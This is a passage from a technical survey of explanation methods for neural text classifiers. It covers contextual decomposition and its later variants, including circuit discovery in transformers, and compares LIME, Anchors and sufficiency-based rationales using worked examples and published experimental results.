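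Contextual decomposition gave clearly separate interaction scores to positive and negative negations. These scores lay at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in phrases of fewer than five words, so negation was among the strongest interactions the LSTM had learned. Leave one out was the only other method compared that could produce interaction scores. Its scores for the two kinds of negation overlapped around zero, so it missed many negations.

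Murdoch and colleagues also averaged the vector $\beta_T$ over all occurrences of each word and each two-part interaction, then looked for the nearest neighbours of a few examples. The neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". They describe this evidence as anecdotal.

### An arithmetic task with a known answer

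Because nobody knows the correct score for "favorite" in a real LSTM, Arras and colleagues tested explanation methods on a task where the correct scores are known. An LSTM with a single hidden unit read a sequence of random numbers, two of which were marked by their position in the input vector, and learned to output either their sum or their difference. A good explanation should give each marked number a score that rises and falls with its value, with the sign reversed for the subtracted number, and give every other number a score of zero.

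They trained 50 networks on each task and computed the correlation between each number and its score, in percent. A perfect result is 100 for both numbers in addition, and 100 and −100 in subtraction. The last column gives the two relevant positions' share of the total score.

| Task and method | First number | Second number | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | 99.92 |
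| Addition, gradient | 99.960 | 99.954 | 99.68 |
| Subtraction, contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| Subtraction, gradient | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |

Contextual decomposition is almost perfect on addition but fails on subtraction, where it usually gets even the sign of the first number's contribution wrong. Its results also varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 39 and 29 points for the two numbers. Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers, so the network has to remember which came first, and it does this with its gates. Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates were saturated (close to 0 or 1), which made splitting them into shares inaccurate.

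This result is serious because language also depends on order, and contextual decomposition is supposed to find interactions in the products of gates. However, a network with one hidden unit is very different from a sentiment classifier with 168. Arras and colleagues regard success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

Their second test used real sentences from SST and an LSTM that chose among five degrees of sentiment. They deleted up to three words per sentence, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how much accuracy fell on sentences the model had classified correctly. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and leave one out (based on probabilities) scores 100, contextual decomposition scored 92 and gradient scored 66. When they instead deleted the lowest-scoring words from misclassified sentences, to see whether this corrected the prediction,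 contextual decomposition scored only 36. It was therefore much better at finding words that supported a label than words that counted against it. The test used only single-word scores, so it didn't evaluate the phrase scores that are the method's main purpose.

### Who chooses the phrase

Contextual decomposition has no procedure for choosing which phrase to score, so the user has to name one. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) acknowledge in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* that no earlier work had explained how to search the many possible groups of words for a few worth showing to a reader.

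According to Singh and colleagues, scoring one phrase takes about as much computation as running the network once. Scoring all 12,880 phrases of a 160-word review would therefore take more than twice as many runs as LIME's default. A review of 40 words, the limit Murdoch and colleagues set for Yelp, has 820 phrases.

Even with a complete list of scores, one would still need a rule for choosing which phrases to show. The highest-scoring phrase in a uniformly positive review is likely to be most of the review, because each additional positive word tends to raise the score. Dividing by the number of words would favour single words and lose the interactions between them. A high score also doesn't make a phrase sufficient for the prediction. A phrase with a score of 2 for "positive" can appear in a review that the model labels negative, if the outside part is −3.

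Even the sign of the score depends on which phrase the user chooses. In the same review, with the same LSTM, "my favorite" scores strongly positive and "used to be my favorite" scores negative, and both scores can be correct.

For their 2018 phrase experiments, Murdoch and colleagues chose phrases independently of the network, using a logistic regression, the human labels in SST or a list of negation words. The experiments therefore show how the method scores phrases already considered interesting, but not whether its scores would lead a user to the phrase that decided a prediction.

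## Later versions of contextual decomposition: hierarchies, context and transformers

The inside part β is supposed to hold only what comes from the chosen phrase. The main objection to contextual decomposition is that, in the LSTM equations, β changes even when only the other words in the text change.

### How other words get into β

The first route is the output gate, which multiplies the phrase's share and which Murdoch and colleagues left whole:

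$$o_t = \sigma\bigl(W_o x_t + V_o(\beta_{t-1} + \gamma_{t-1}) + b_o\bigr)$$

The gate depends on $\gamma_{t-1}$, the other words' contribution to the hidden state. In the invented example for "not bad", the phrase's share of the tanh was 0.424 and the gate was 0.8, so β was 0.339. If a different sentence opening lowered the gate to 0.4, β would fall to 0.170. After the phrase ends, the current word $x_t$ is also outside the phrase, so the last word of a review can rescale the score of a phrase at its beginning.

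The second route is the averaging over orders. The phrase's share of the memory's tanh is the average of two changes. One measures the phrase alone, but the other measures what the phrase adds to everything else, so it depends on the outside part:

$$\tanh(\beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t) - \tanh(\gamma^c_t)$$ With the inside part fixed at 0.54, as in the example, the share varies like this:

| Outside part of the memory | Phrase's share of the tanh |
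|---|---|
| 0 | 0.493 |
| 0.40 | 0.424 |
| 2.00 | 0.258 |

The share shrinks because tanh flattens for large inputs. The forget and input gates use the same averaging, so the effect can build up from word to word. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) traced the effect through the gates and concluded that the method's scores depend on the phrase's context.

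How much this matters depends on how curved the functions are at the inputs they receive. For small inputs, tanh is nearly a straight line, so the outside part makes little difference. The dependence is strongest near saturation, where Arras and colleagues suspected that the method fails.

A phrase's role in a prediction does depend on the rest of the text, but contextual decomposition puts the products of the phrase with other words in the outside part to keep the context out. The resulting score is a mixture, neither the phrase's value on its own nor its full effect in this text. This is a particular problem for interaction scores, because when the method scores "not" in "not bad", the word "bad" is part of the context and has already influenced the result.

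### Interdependence between words

The measure of interaction that Saphra and Lopez built on contextual decomposition also has this problem. They first computed it in *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), using the raw scores instead of the hidden states. A value of 0 means that two sets of words contribute independently.

Besides English sentences, they tested the measure on an artificial language modelled on "either … or". They generated a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and inserted 1,000 instances of a rule in which a fixed number of other tokens separates an opening symbol from a closing symbol. In one version of the corpus, the sequences between the two symbols also appeared often elsewhere, so an LSTM could memorise them, while in the other they appeared only inside the rule.

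The LSTM trained with familiar sequences learned the rule sooner, but failed when the test put new tokens between the symbols. Contextual decomposition suggested why. When the phrase was only the opening symbol, its inside part still predicted the closing symbol at the right position, so the network had learned the link. But the opening symbol's interdependence with the tokens after it was much higher than in the other network, and it rose during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs build long-range connections out of short sequences they already know. In a later paper, they caution that familiar sequences would speed up learning anyway, because of how errors propagate backwards through the network, so they use the interdependence as evidence rather than the speed.

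Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that changing the outside words might change the score of the phrase. They call this error crucial for their measure, but they don't report its size. Comparing two networks would cancel the error if it were the same in both. But these networks differ in how they process the outside words, so the error may differ too.

### Merging phrases into a tree

Singh and colleagues worked on a different gap, the lack of a procedure for choosing phrases. Their agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) starts from single words and grows them into longer phrases:

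1. It scores every word by contextual decomposition and puts the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. It removes the groups at the top of the queue and adds them to the tree. A setting controls how close to the highest score a group must be.
3. For each of these groups, it creates new candidates by adding one neighbouring word.
4. It puts each candidate in the queue, ranked by how much the extra word raised the score.
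5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has selected all the words.

Suppose the text is "not very good" and the scores for "positive" are −0.6 for "not", 0.1 for "very" and 1.2 for "good". "Good" enters the tree first. If "very good" scores 1.9, it is added to the queue with a priority of 0.7 and comes out next. If the whole text scores −1.4, it goes to the back of the queue with a priority of −3.3. The tree shows "very" strengthening "good" and "not" reversing both.

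In one film review that the LSTM misclassified, the tree gave a correct positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a correct negative score to a longer phrase about the film's failure to rise above the ordinary. The score became positive only when the tree joined the two phrases. Singh and colleagues infer that the LSTM had learned a wrong interaction between them, which a list of word weights couldn't have shown.

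They also changed the rules of the decomposition so that it would work on deep image networks, where the original rules did poorly. For a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the inside part is simply ReLU(β), with no averaging. For a layer that multiplies by weights *W* and adds a bias *b*, the two parts share the bias in proportion to their size:

$$r = \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|} \qquad \beta' = W\beta + r\,b$$

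Here *r* is the inside part's share of the bias, and β′ is the inside part after the layer.

The ReLU rule removes the averaging that let context affect the inside part, but Jin and colleagues point out that the bias rule still makes the inside part depend on the context through γ. If *W*β is 2 and the bias is 1, the inside part is 2.5 when *W*γ is 2 and 2.2 when *W*γ is 8. The ReLU rule can also miss a phrase's negative effect. If β is −1 and γ is 3, the phrase lowers the output from 3 to 2, but its inside part is zero.

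### What eleven graduate students made of the trees

Singh and colleagues tested the trees on eleven graduate students from their own institution who had taken a machine-learning class. In the first task, the students saw explanations of two predictions from each of two models and had to pick the more accurate model. For film reviews, the weaker model was a copy of the LSTM with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each model was right on one of the two examples, so the students could not choose by counting correct predictions.

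On film reviews, the students did better than chance only with ACD or plain contextual decomposition. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion (replacing a group of words with a blank and recording the change in the output) was statistically significant, but its lead over plain contextual decomposition was not. For text, the experiment therefore supports phrase scores more than it supports the tree. Each method received only 33 answers per dataset, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the tree.

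In the second task, the students ranked explanations of a correct prediction by how much they helped them trust the model. On film reviews, ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method, including plain contextual decomposition. This suggests that the students found the trees convincing. But all the predictions were correct and came from the better model, so the task did not test whether the trees would also lead students to trust an explanation wrongly.

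### From a tree to a rationale

A tree contains many phrases, so to turn it into a rationale, the user sets a threshold and keeps the phrases whose score for the predicted label exceeds it. For "not very good", the model presumably predicts "negative". If the score for "negative" is the score for "positive" with the sign reversed, "not" scores 0.6 and the whole text scores 1.4, so with a threshold of 1 the rationale is all three words. For the label "positive", the same threshold would keep both "good" and "very good", and the user would need another rule to choose between them.

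Jin and colleagues used this procedure on TACRED, a dataset where a model must name the relation between two people or organisations in a sentence. They extracted "a sister" next to a person's name as the pattern behind a prediction of "siblings", using the merging algorithm with their own phrase scores. The original contextual decomposition scores failed on the same example. Other patterns included "chief engineer of the" before an organisation's name, for predictions that someone was a top member of that organisation.

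These patterns are short and readable, and the procedure finds them without scoring every phrase. However, a score above the threshold doesn't guarantee that the phrase alone would keep the label, whereas an anchor's precision gives such a guarantee for its perturbations. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 review, describes a top-down alternative that recursively divides the text according to the interactions it detects. This method needs no decomposition equations, so it applies to any architecture.

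### Averaging over replaced contexts

Jin and colleagues based their scores on their answer to the context objection. They argue that the effect of combining two phrases is the value of the combination minus the values of the two phrases on their own, so a phrase's own value must stay the same when the words around it change.

The simplest way to get such a value is to feed the phrase to the model by itself, but a model may behave strangely on fragments. Jin and colleagues showed this by adding isolated words with reversed labels to an LSTM's training data. The network's accuracy on full sentences did not drop, but the correlation between its scores for isolated words and the coefficients of a linear model fell to −0.38.

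Their alternative, sampling and occlusion (SOC), keeps the phrase in a full sentence but replaces its neighbours:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\hat{x}_\delta \in S} \Bigl[ s(x_{-\delta}; \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\{\delta, p\}}; \hat{x}_\delta; 0_p) \Bigr]$$

The function *s* gives the model's raw score for a label, and δ marks the *N* words around the phrase *p*. A language model trained on the same corpus generates a set *S* of replacements $\hat{x}_\delta$ for those words. For each replacement, the method runs the classifier once with the phrase and once with padding (a blank token, written $0_p$) in its place, and averages the differences in score. Jin and colleagues used 20 replacements with *N* = 10, so each phrase takes 40 runs, compared with about one for contextual decomposition.

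The toy text "Good, not bad" shows what the averaging does. If the method only removes "good", the output stays positive because of "not bad", so "good" scores 0. If the method also averages over replacements for the other two words, "not" and "bad" are rarely both present, so removing "good" usually flips the output. "Good" then scores close to 1, as does the pair "not bad", while "not" and "bad" each score close to 0. Subtracting the two single-word scores from the pair's score gives nearly the whole interaction between "not" and "bad".

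Jin and colleagues also use sampling inside the network, in a method called sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD). SCD replaces the average over orders with an average over sampled contexts. The inside part of each activation function is the mean of σ(*h*) − σ(*h* − β), where *h* is the function's input in a sampled context.

The methods were then compared by how well their word scores correlated with a linear model's coefficients, and their phrase scores with human sentiment ratings. The figures are for film reviews. GradSHAP combines integrated gradients and SHAP.

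| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The new methods, SOC and SCD, have a small lead on the LSTM. On BERT, a transformer, they do far better than contextual decomposition, though SCD barely improves on GradSHAP. Contextual decomposition does even worse on TACRED with BERT, where its correlation for words is 0.01, compared with 0.80 for SOC.

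The evaluation favours the new methods, because the linear coefficients and the human ratings both ignore context, as the new scores are meant to do. Jin and colleagues tested whether averaging alone could explain the gain by averaging every method's scores over all occurrences of a word or phrase. This raised contextual decomposition's correlation for words on BERT only from 0.23 to 0.36.

They also asked people to rank the explanations by how much each one would make them trust the model. SOC ranked above ACD and GradSHAP for BERT, and SCD ranked above contextual decomposition for the LSTM.

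Jin and colleagues recognise a drawback of independence from context. A score averaged over many contexts describes how the model treats a phrase in general, and they class the task as a form of global explanation. In the Yelp phrase "used to be my favorite", SOC would probably score "favorite" as positive regardless of how the word affected this particular prediction. The independence is also incomplete, because SOC leaves words more than ten places away unchanged.

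### Splitting attention

The 2018 equations have no rule for attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between words. An attention layer has several heads, and in each head every position produces a query, a key and a value vector. The match between one position's query and another's key determines a weight, the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

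Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split the query, key and value with the bias rule above, then compute the inside part from inside parts alone:

$$\beta_{\text{att}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^\top \beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}} \qquad \beta_{\text{probs}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{att}}) \qquad \beta_z = \beta_{\text{probs}}\, \beta_{\text{value}}$$

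Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vector. At every step, the outside part is the network's actual value minus the inside part, so it again includes all the products of inside and outside terms.

Suppose a head looks at two positions with match scores of 2 and 0, and the inside parts of those scores are 1 and 0. The real weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the inside weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the values are 1 and −1, with inside parts of 0.6 and 0, the head's output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The inside part of the output is 0.73 × 0.6 = 0.44, and the remaining 0.32 is outside.

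Under these equations, a first-layer position outside the phrase has a query with no inside part, so all its inside match scores are zero and the softmax spreads the weight evenly. In a text of 20 tokens, a word of the phrase gets an inside weight of 0.05 from that position, whether its actual attention weight is 0.9 or 0.01. The inside and outside parts still add up exactly, but much of the effect of attending to a word ends up in the outside part.

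Transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its own spread. The spread depends on the inside and outside parts together, so it can't simply be split between them. Hsu and colleagues give no formula for this step. Jin and colleagues found that SCD worked better when they treated the spread as a fixed number for short phrases. The division is then linear, so each part can be divided separately, but the fixed number still comes from the whole text. This number plays much the same role as the undivided output gate in the LSTM.

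### From phrases to circuits

Hsu and colleagues used their equations to find circuits, the small sets of a network's components that carry out a particular task, rather than to score words. The output of one attention head takes the place of the phrase. The outside part is the head's average output on a reference set of texts, and the inside part is its output on this text minus that average.

The search starts at the model's output and works backwards. It carries each head's inside part forward to the output, measures its effect on the task and keeps the heads with the strongest effect. It repeats this with those heads as the new targets, ranking the heads that feed into them by the size of the inside part relative to the outside part. It then removes any head that the circuit performs better without, and stops when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves.

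The tests used three tasks for which researchers had already worked out circuits by hand. In one, GPT-2 small must complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The method's ranking of heads matched the manual circuits with an average ROC-AUC of 0.97. It took seconds, whereas ACDC, an earlier automated search, often took hours. EAP, a faster gradient-based approximation, was about as quick as the method but slightly less accurate on two tasks. The circuits the method found contained 0.4%, 5.5% and 31.3% of the model's components in the three tasks. On a standard measure of performance, they beat at least 80% of random circuits that were much larger.

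The manual circuits still did better than automatic ones of the same size, and a circuit with a good average score could make many errors. On the third task, in which a four-layer model predicts the next variable name in a piece of documentation, the circuit kept 88% of the model's average lead for the right name over the best wrong one. But it gave the right name on only 57% of the examples, all of which the full model got right.

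Hsu and colleagues mention that their ranking inside the network has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a head helps or hinders the task. A later method, *Causal Head Gating* (2025), tests this by fitting a gate to each head twice, once with pressure to keep the gate open and once with pressure to close it. If the gate stays open under pressure to close, the head helps the task. If it closes under pressure to stay open, the head hinders the task. If it follows the pressure both times, the head is irrelevant.

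Taking whole heads as the unit may be a deeper limitation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts, and reports that the parts in attention layers usually span several heads. When a computation is spread across heads like this, a ranking of single heads would divide it, and some of the pieces could be too weak to make the list.

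## Why the methods pick different words

LIME, Anchors and contextual decomposition disagree largely because a highlighted word can stand for four different things:

- Average importance: across many altered copies of the text, the model's output tends to be higher when the word is there.
- Sufficiency: as long as the word stays, the label stays, however the rest of the text changes.
- Necessity: without the word, the label changes.
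- Contribution: the model's score is a sum of parts, and one part comes from the word.

LIME estimates a word's average importance, Anchors looks for words that are sufficient for the prediction, and contextual decomposition computes contributions to the raw score. None of the three measures whether a word is necessary for the prediction, though many readers probably assume that a coloured word is.

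*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the sentence "I hate women". In a perfect hate-speech classifier, "women" should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful, but fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. One importance score per word can't express both facts, so Balkır and colleagues give each word two scores. For words that name a group, they expected high sufficiency to go with false alarms on neutral sentences, such as "I live with two [group]", and low necessity to go with false alarms on abuse of other targets, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". They report that the two scores do correspond to different kinds of false alarm. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) also uses necessity and sufficiency, to sort the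 features that correlate with a label.

### Four answers for "Good, not bad"

The toy classifier returns "positive" for "good", or for "not" together with "bad". Contextual decomposition needs a network, but a single linear layer can compute this rule. Each of these two scores is above zero exactly when the rule returns "positive":

$$A = 2\,\text{good} + \text{not} + \text{bad} - 1.5$$
$$B = 1.6\,\text{good} + 1.4\,\text{not} + 0.2\,\text{bad} - 1.5$$

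Each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. A linear score is easy to divide because each word present contributes its coefficient and the constant goes to the outside part.

| | good | not | bad | not + bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (equally weighted fit) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sufficient | yes | no | no | yes |
| Necessary | no | no | no | no |
| Contribution to score A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
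| Contribution to score B | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

LIME ranks "good" first and ties "not" with "bad", while Anchors returns only "good" and does not show that "not" and "bad" together are also sufficient. In one experiment, Lopardo and Garreau explained the same review for this rule and for a simpler rule that checks only for "good". Anchors returned the same explanation for both classifiers, so its output could not reveal that one of them also predicts "positive" when a review contains both "not" and "bad".

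No word is necessary in the full toy text, because deleting any one word leaves the label unchanged. But Balkır and colleagues define necessity over a neighbourhood of similar texts that contain the word and have the same label. With the eight subsets of the toy text as the neighbourhood, "good" has a necessity of 0.75, because deleting it changes the label in three of the four positive subsets that contain it. The necessity of "not" is 1/3.

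Each word's contribution depends on the network. Scores A and B give the same label for all eight subsets, but "bad" contributes as much as "not" to score A and almost nothing to score B. A reader of the explanation for score B might conclude that "bad" hardly matters, although a text with "not" but neither "bad" nor "good" would be negative.

Neither score contains an interaction, because "not bad" contributes exactly the sum of what its two words contribute separately. The interaction appears only when the classifier turns the score into a label by checking whether it is above zero. "Not bad" therefore counts as an interaction in the label but not in the score, even if no method makes an error.

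Shapley values can divide the label (1 for "positive") among the words, which gives "good" 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. These shares add up to 1, while the LIME-style weights add up to 1.25. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) compares Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, sets of words that are enough to produce the prediction, but not if any word is removed. It concludes that both are true explanations of different kinds, and that they can differ even for trivial models. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls Shapley values a "neighbourhood" explanation and minimal sufficient subsets a "pointwise" one. Anchors falls between the two because it looks for a sufficient set but tests it on a neighbourhood of altered texts.

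### Why sufficient sets are not unique

Any text that gives a model more reasons than it needs has several sufficient sets. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, designed a method that returns several of them. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of words that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when a placeholder (the average of all word vectors) replaces every other word. The method works in three steps:

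1. It masks the words one at a time, always choosing the word whose loss lowers the output least, until none are left.
2. It restores words, starting with the last one it masked, until the output reaches the threshold. These words are one sufficient subset.
3. It sets them aside and repeats the search on the remaining text, stopping when that text no longer reaches the threshold.

For "Good, not bad", this procedure finds both "good" and "not, bad". The order depends on how it breaks a tie at the start.

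Carter and colleagues tested the method on an LSTM that predicts how highly a beer reviewer rated the aroma. In one review, the method found three separate sets of words that were each enough for a high predicted rating. Most reviews had one or two such sets. The search masks every word in turn, so finding the first set in a 100-word review takes about 5,000 runs of the model, about as many as LIME uses by default.

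They also built rationales from LIME's ranking by adding words in order of weight until the output reached the threshold. The median rationale was 7.2% of the review, compared with 3.9% for their own method, and the longest was 84%, compared with 17.3%. Words with high average importance often repeat each other's evidence, so it can take many of them to reach a threshold even if LIME ranked them correctly.

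The same experiments included a convolutional network that predicted aroma about as accurately as the LSTM. A subset of words that was sufficient for one network was usually insufficient for the other. So the same method can give different rationales for the same review when the models differ.

Carter's method can miss sufficient sets because the sets it finds can't share words. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a beer review where "Tastes, good" and "Tastes, refreshing" are both minimal sufficient sets. Once the method has used "Tastes" in one set, it can't find the other. Many other methods of this type return only one set.

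### Sufficient in which texts?

An anchor and a sufficient input subset both describe altered copies of one text. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, use "deletion sufficiency" to mean that the label stays the same after words are deleted from the original text. A stronger notion requires every text that contains the explanation to have the same label.

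The stronger notion of sufficiency often fails for language. "Great" is positive and "not great" is negative, so "great" isn't a sufficient explanation even for the one-word text "great". Weinbauer and colleagues prove that a method can give every text a sufficient explanation only if no text contains another text with a different label. In SST-2, a sentiment dataset of 66,973 film-review sentences and phrases, 21% of the items are contained in an item with the opposite label. The share is high partly because SST-2 includes fragments of its own sentences, but no method can give every text a sufficient explanation if the classifier reproduces those labels.

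In the toy classifier, "good" does meet the stronger standard, but only because the rule is crude enough to call "not good" positive.

Every text has a set of words that meets deletion sufficiency, because the whole text does. Under the toy rule, deleting words can never turn a negative text positive, so every set of words from a negative text is sufficient, including the empty set. Carter's method returns nothing when the placeholder text alone reaches the threshold, on the grounds that no particular word is responsible for such a default decision.

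### LIME and Anchors on three sets of reviews

Lopardo and Garreau's 2022 experiment measured the disagreement on a model with a known ranking of words. They explained positive predictions of a logistic regression on restaurant, Yelp and IMDB reviews. The model's input was TF-IDF scores, so the contribution of word *j* to the prediction for a review *z* is its coefficient times its score, $\lambda_j \phi(z)_j$. For a method *E*, their index is

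$$\ell_E = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{z \in C} J\bigl(E_N(z), \Lambda_N(z)\bigr)$$

Here *C* is the set of test reviews, $E_N(z)$ is the method's top *N* words for a review *z*, $\Lambda_N(z)$ is the *N* words with the largest true contributions, and *J* is the Jaccard index (1 for identical sets). Anchors determines the length of its explanation, so *N* is the number of words in the review's anchor, and LIME's list has the same length.

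| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, agreement | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors, agreement | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| LIME, seconds per explanation | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Anchors, seconds per explanation | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

LIME found nearly all the top words in every dataset, while Anchors missed most of them on the longer reviews. On IMDB, Anchors took about 46 times as long as LIME, and its running time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 165 seconds. Lopardo and Garreau describe LIME as drawing 1,000 copies per text, a fifth of the software's default, so LIME may be slower at the default setting than these timings suggest.

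The index favours LIME because LIME's weights on a model of this kind are approximately proportional to $\lambda_j \phi(z)_j$, the quantity the index measures. LIME may also often have had to name only the single most important word. Its scores on Yelp average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is the spread one would get if 95% of reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Such all-or-nothing scores are typical of one-word lists.

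The index has two problems for Anchors. On a linear model, Anchors favours the words with the highest coefficient times rarity, while the index also gives a word a higher score the more often it appears in the review. A perfect anchor could therefore lose points on a review that repeats a word. The larger problem is that a confident prediction has many short anchors, and the software picks almost at random among them.

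A low index therefore doesn't show that an anchor is invalid, since its words may well keep the label in 95% of the altered copies. Lopardo and Garreau themselves note that an anchor need not coincide with the most important words. But the index reasonably tests the common reading that an anchor's words are the ones that mattered most, which would usually be wrong on Yelp and IMDB reviews. Carter's comparison had the opposite bias, because it judged LIME's ranking by how quickly it reached sufficiency.

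### Eight sentiment models

A logistic regression is a favourable case for any linear explanation. In *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022) applied LIME, Anchors and SHAP to eight neural sentiment models. Five were transformers, two used convolutional layers and one (bmLSTM) was an LSTM variant. They trained the models on IMDB reviews and explained their predictions on 1,973 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, a film-review site.

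El Zini and colleagues tested the explanations against model behaviour by giving each model only the words of the rationale and measuring its accuracy. For LIME and SHAP, they tried several cutoffs for the weights. The figures below are for a cutoff of 0.1, and results for the other cutoffs are similar.

| Model | Full reviews | LIME words | Anchors words | SHAP words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 89.55 | 93.15 | 68.30 | 88.54 |
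| BERT | 89.86 | 92.60 | 67.28 | 87.63 |
| DistilBERT | 88.77 | 91.05 | 63.91 | 88.40 |
| RoBERTa | 90.26 | 88.34 | 82.32 | 88.25 |
| XLNet | 90.11 | 92.61 | 71.50 | 87.83 |
| bmLSTM | 82.61 | 93.93 | 77.38 | 76.84 |
| CNN-MC | 71.36 | 88.35 | 55.40 | 69.08 |
| USE | 83.05 | 92.74 | 80.43 | 75.45 |

LIME's words gave the highest accuracy for every model, though its lead over SHAP on RoBERTa was only 0.09 points. Anchors' words gave the lowest accuracy for six of the eight models. El Zini and colleagues conclude that LIME is the most faithful of the three methods. They attribute the gains in accuracy over the full text to LIME's rationales concentrating the sentiment.

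Higher accuracy is questionable evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful rationale should lead the model to the same label as the full sentence, even when that label is wrong, so accuracy should not change. El Zini and colleagues compared the outputs with the correct labels, not with the model's own predictions on the full sentences. The "full reviews" column is also a doubtful baseline, because it gives accuracy on IMDB reviews, while the rationales come from Rotten Tomatoes sentences. The apparent 17-point jump for CNN-MC may be mostly a difference between datasets.

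The poor result for Anchors doesn't contradict its 95% guarantee either. This study's version replaced the words outside the anchor with random words of the same part of speech, so the guarantee applies to full-length sentences, not to an input of only "not" and "bad". El Zini and colleagues give a similar reason, that models trained on complete sentences may go wrong on disconnected pieces.

Their other test compared the rationales with human judgement. Ten data scientists, aged 21 to 26, marked the words that supported the sentiment of each sentence. El Zini and colleagues then measured precision (the share of a rationale's words that people had marked), recall (the share of the marked words that the rationale included) and fallout (the share of unmarked words that it included). Anchors, which had come last in the test of model behaviour, agreed best with the human rationales on all eight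 models, although its scores varied more than those of LIME and SHAP.

Rationale length may explain part of the reversal. Sentences averaged 21 words, of which people marked about three. Short rationales tend to do well on precision and fallout, while longer ones preserve more of the text for the keep-only test. El Zini and colleagues don't describe making the methods' word lists equal in length. But a shorter rationale wouldn't improve recall, so Anchors may also have picked words closer to those people marked. The human standard is also inconsistent, since in 934 of the 1,973 sentences no word appeared in every annotator's rationale.

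The choice of method also changed which model seemed most explainable. On the keep-only test, bmLSTM scored best with LIME, RoBERTa with Anchors and ALBERT with SHAP.

### The three methods side by side

| | LIME | Anchors | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Outputs for altered texts | Labels for altered texts | Weights and internal states |
| Output | A signed weight for each word | A set of words without weights | A signed score for a phrase that the user names |
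| Interactions | Spread over the single words | Possible within the set, but not shown separately | Phrase score minus the scores of its parts |
| What is guaranteed | No match with the model's output on the text itself | Label holds in about 95% of altered copies, with high probability | Phrase and remainder add up to the raw score |
| Cost | 5,000 runs by default | Varies widely and can be far higher on long texts | About one run per phrase |
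| Main free choices | Sampling, kernel width, number of words | Replacement words, threshold, search width | The phrase, and the rules for dividing gates and products |

LIME does not guarantee that its surrogate matches the model's output at the explained input. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) presents a method that requires this match.

The time Anchors takes to run is still a practical obstacle. *MAnchors* (2025) tries to speed up the method by reusing and adapting rules from earlier explanations, and tests this on tables, images and 2,100 film-review comments. For the images, it uses a sample of 2,000 because running Anchors on the full set took too long.

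LIME users also have more choices to make than before. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists versions that sample near the decision boundary, use a model's attention weights to narrow the search, or replace words with similar ones. Two people who both report "LIME weights" may therefore have run the model on quite different texts.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices such as what it means for a word to be absent and which altered texts count as close to the original. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, and that researchers should report the assumptions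 behind each. This is sound advice for LIME and contextual decomposition scores, but an explanation can still be wrong. LIME can misestimate the weights it is meant to estimate when the sample is small, and Anchors can return a word that the classifier ignores.

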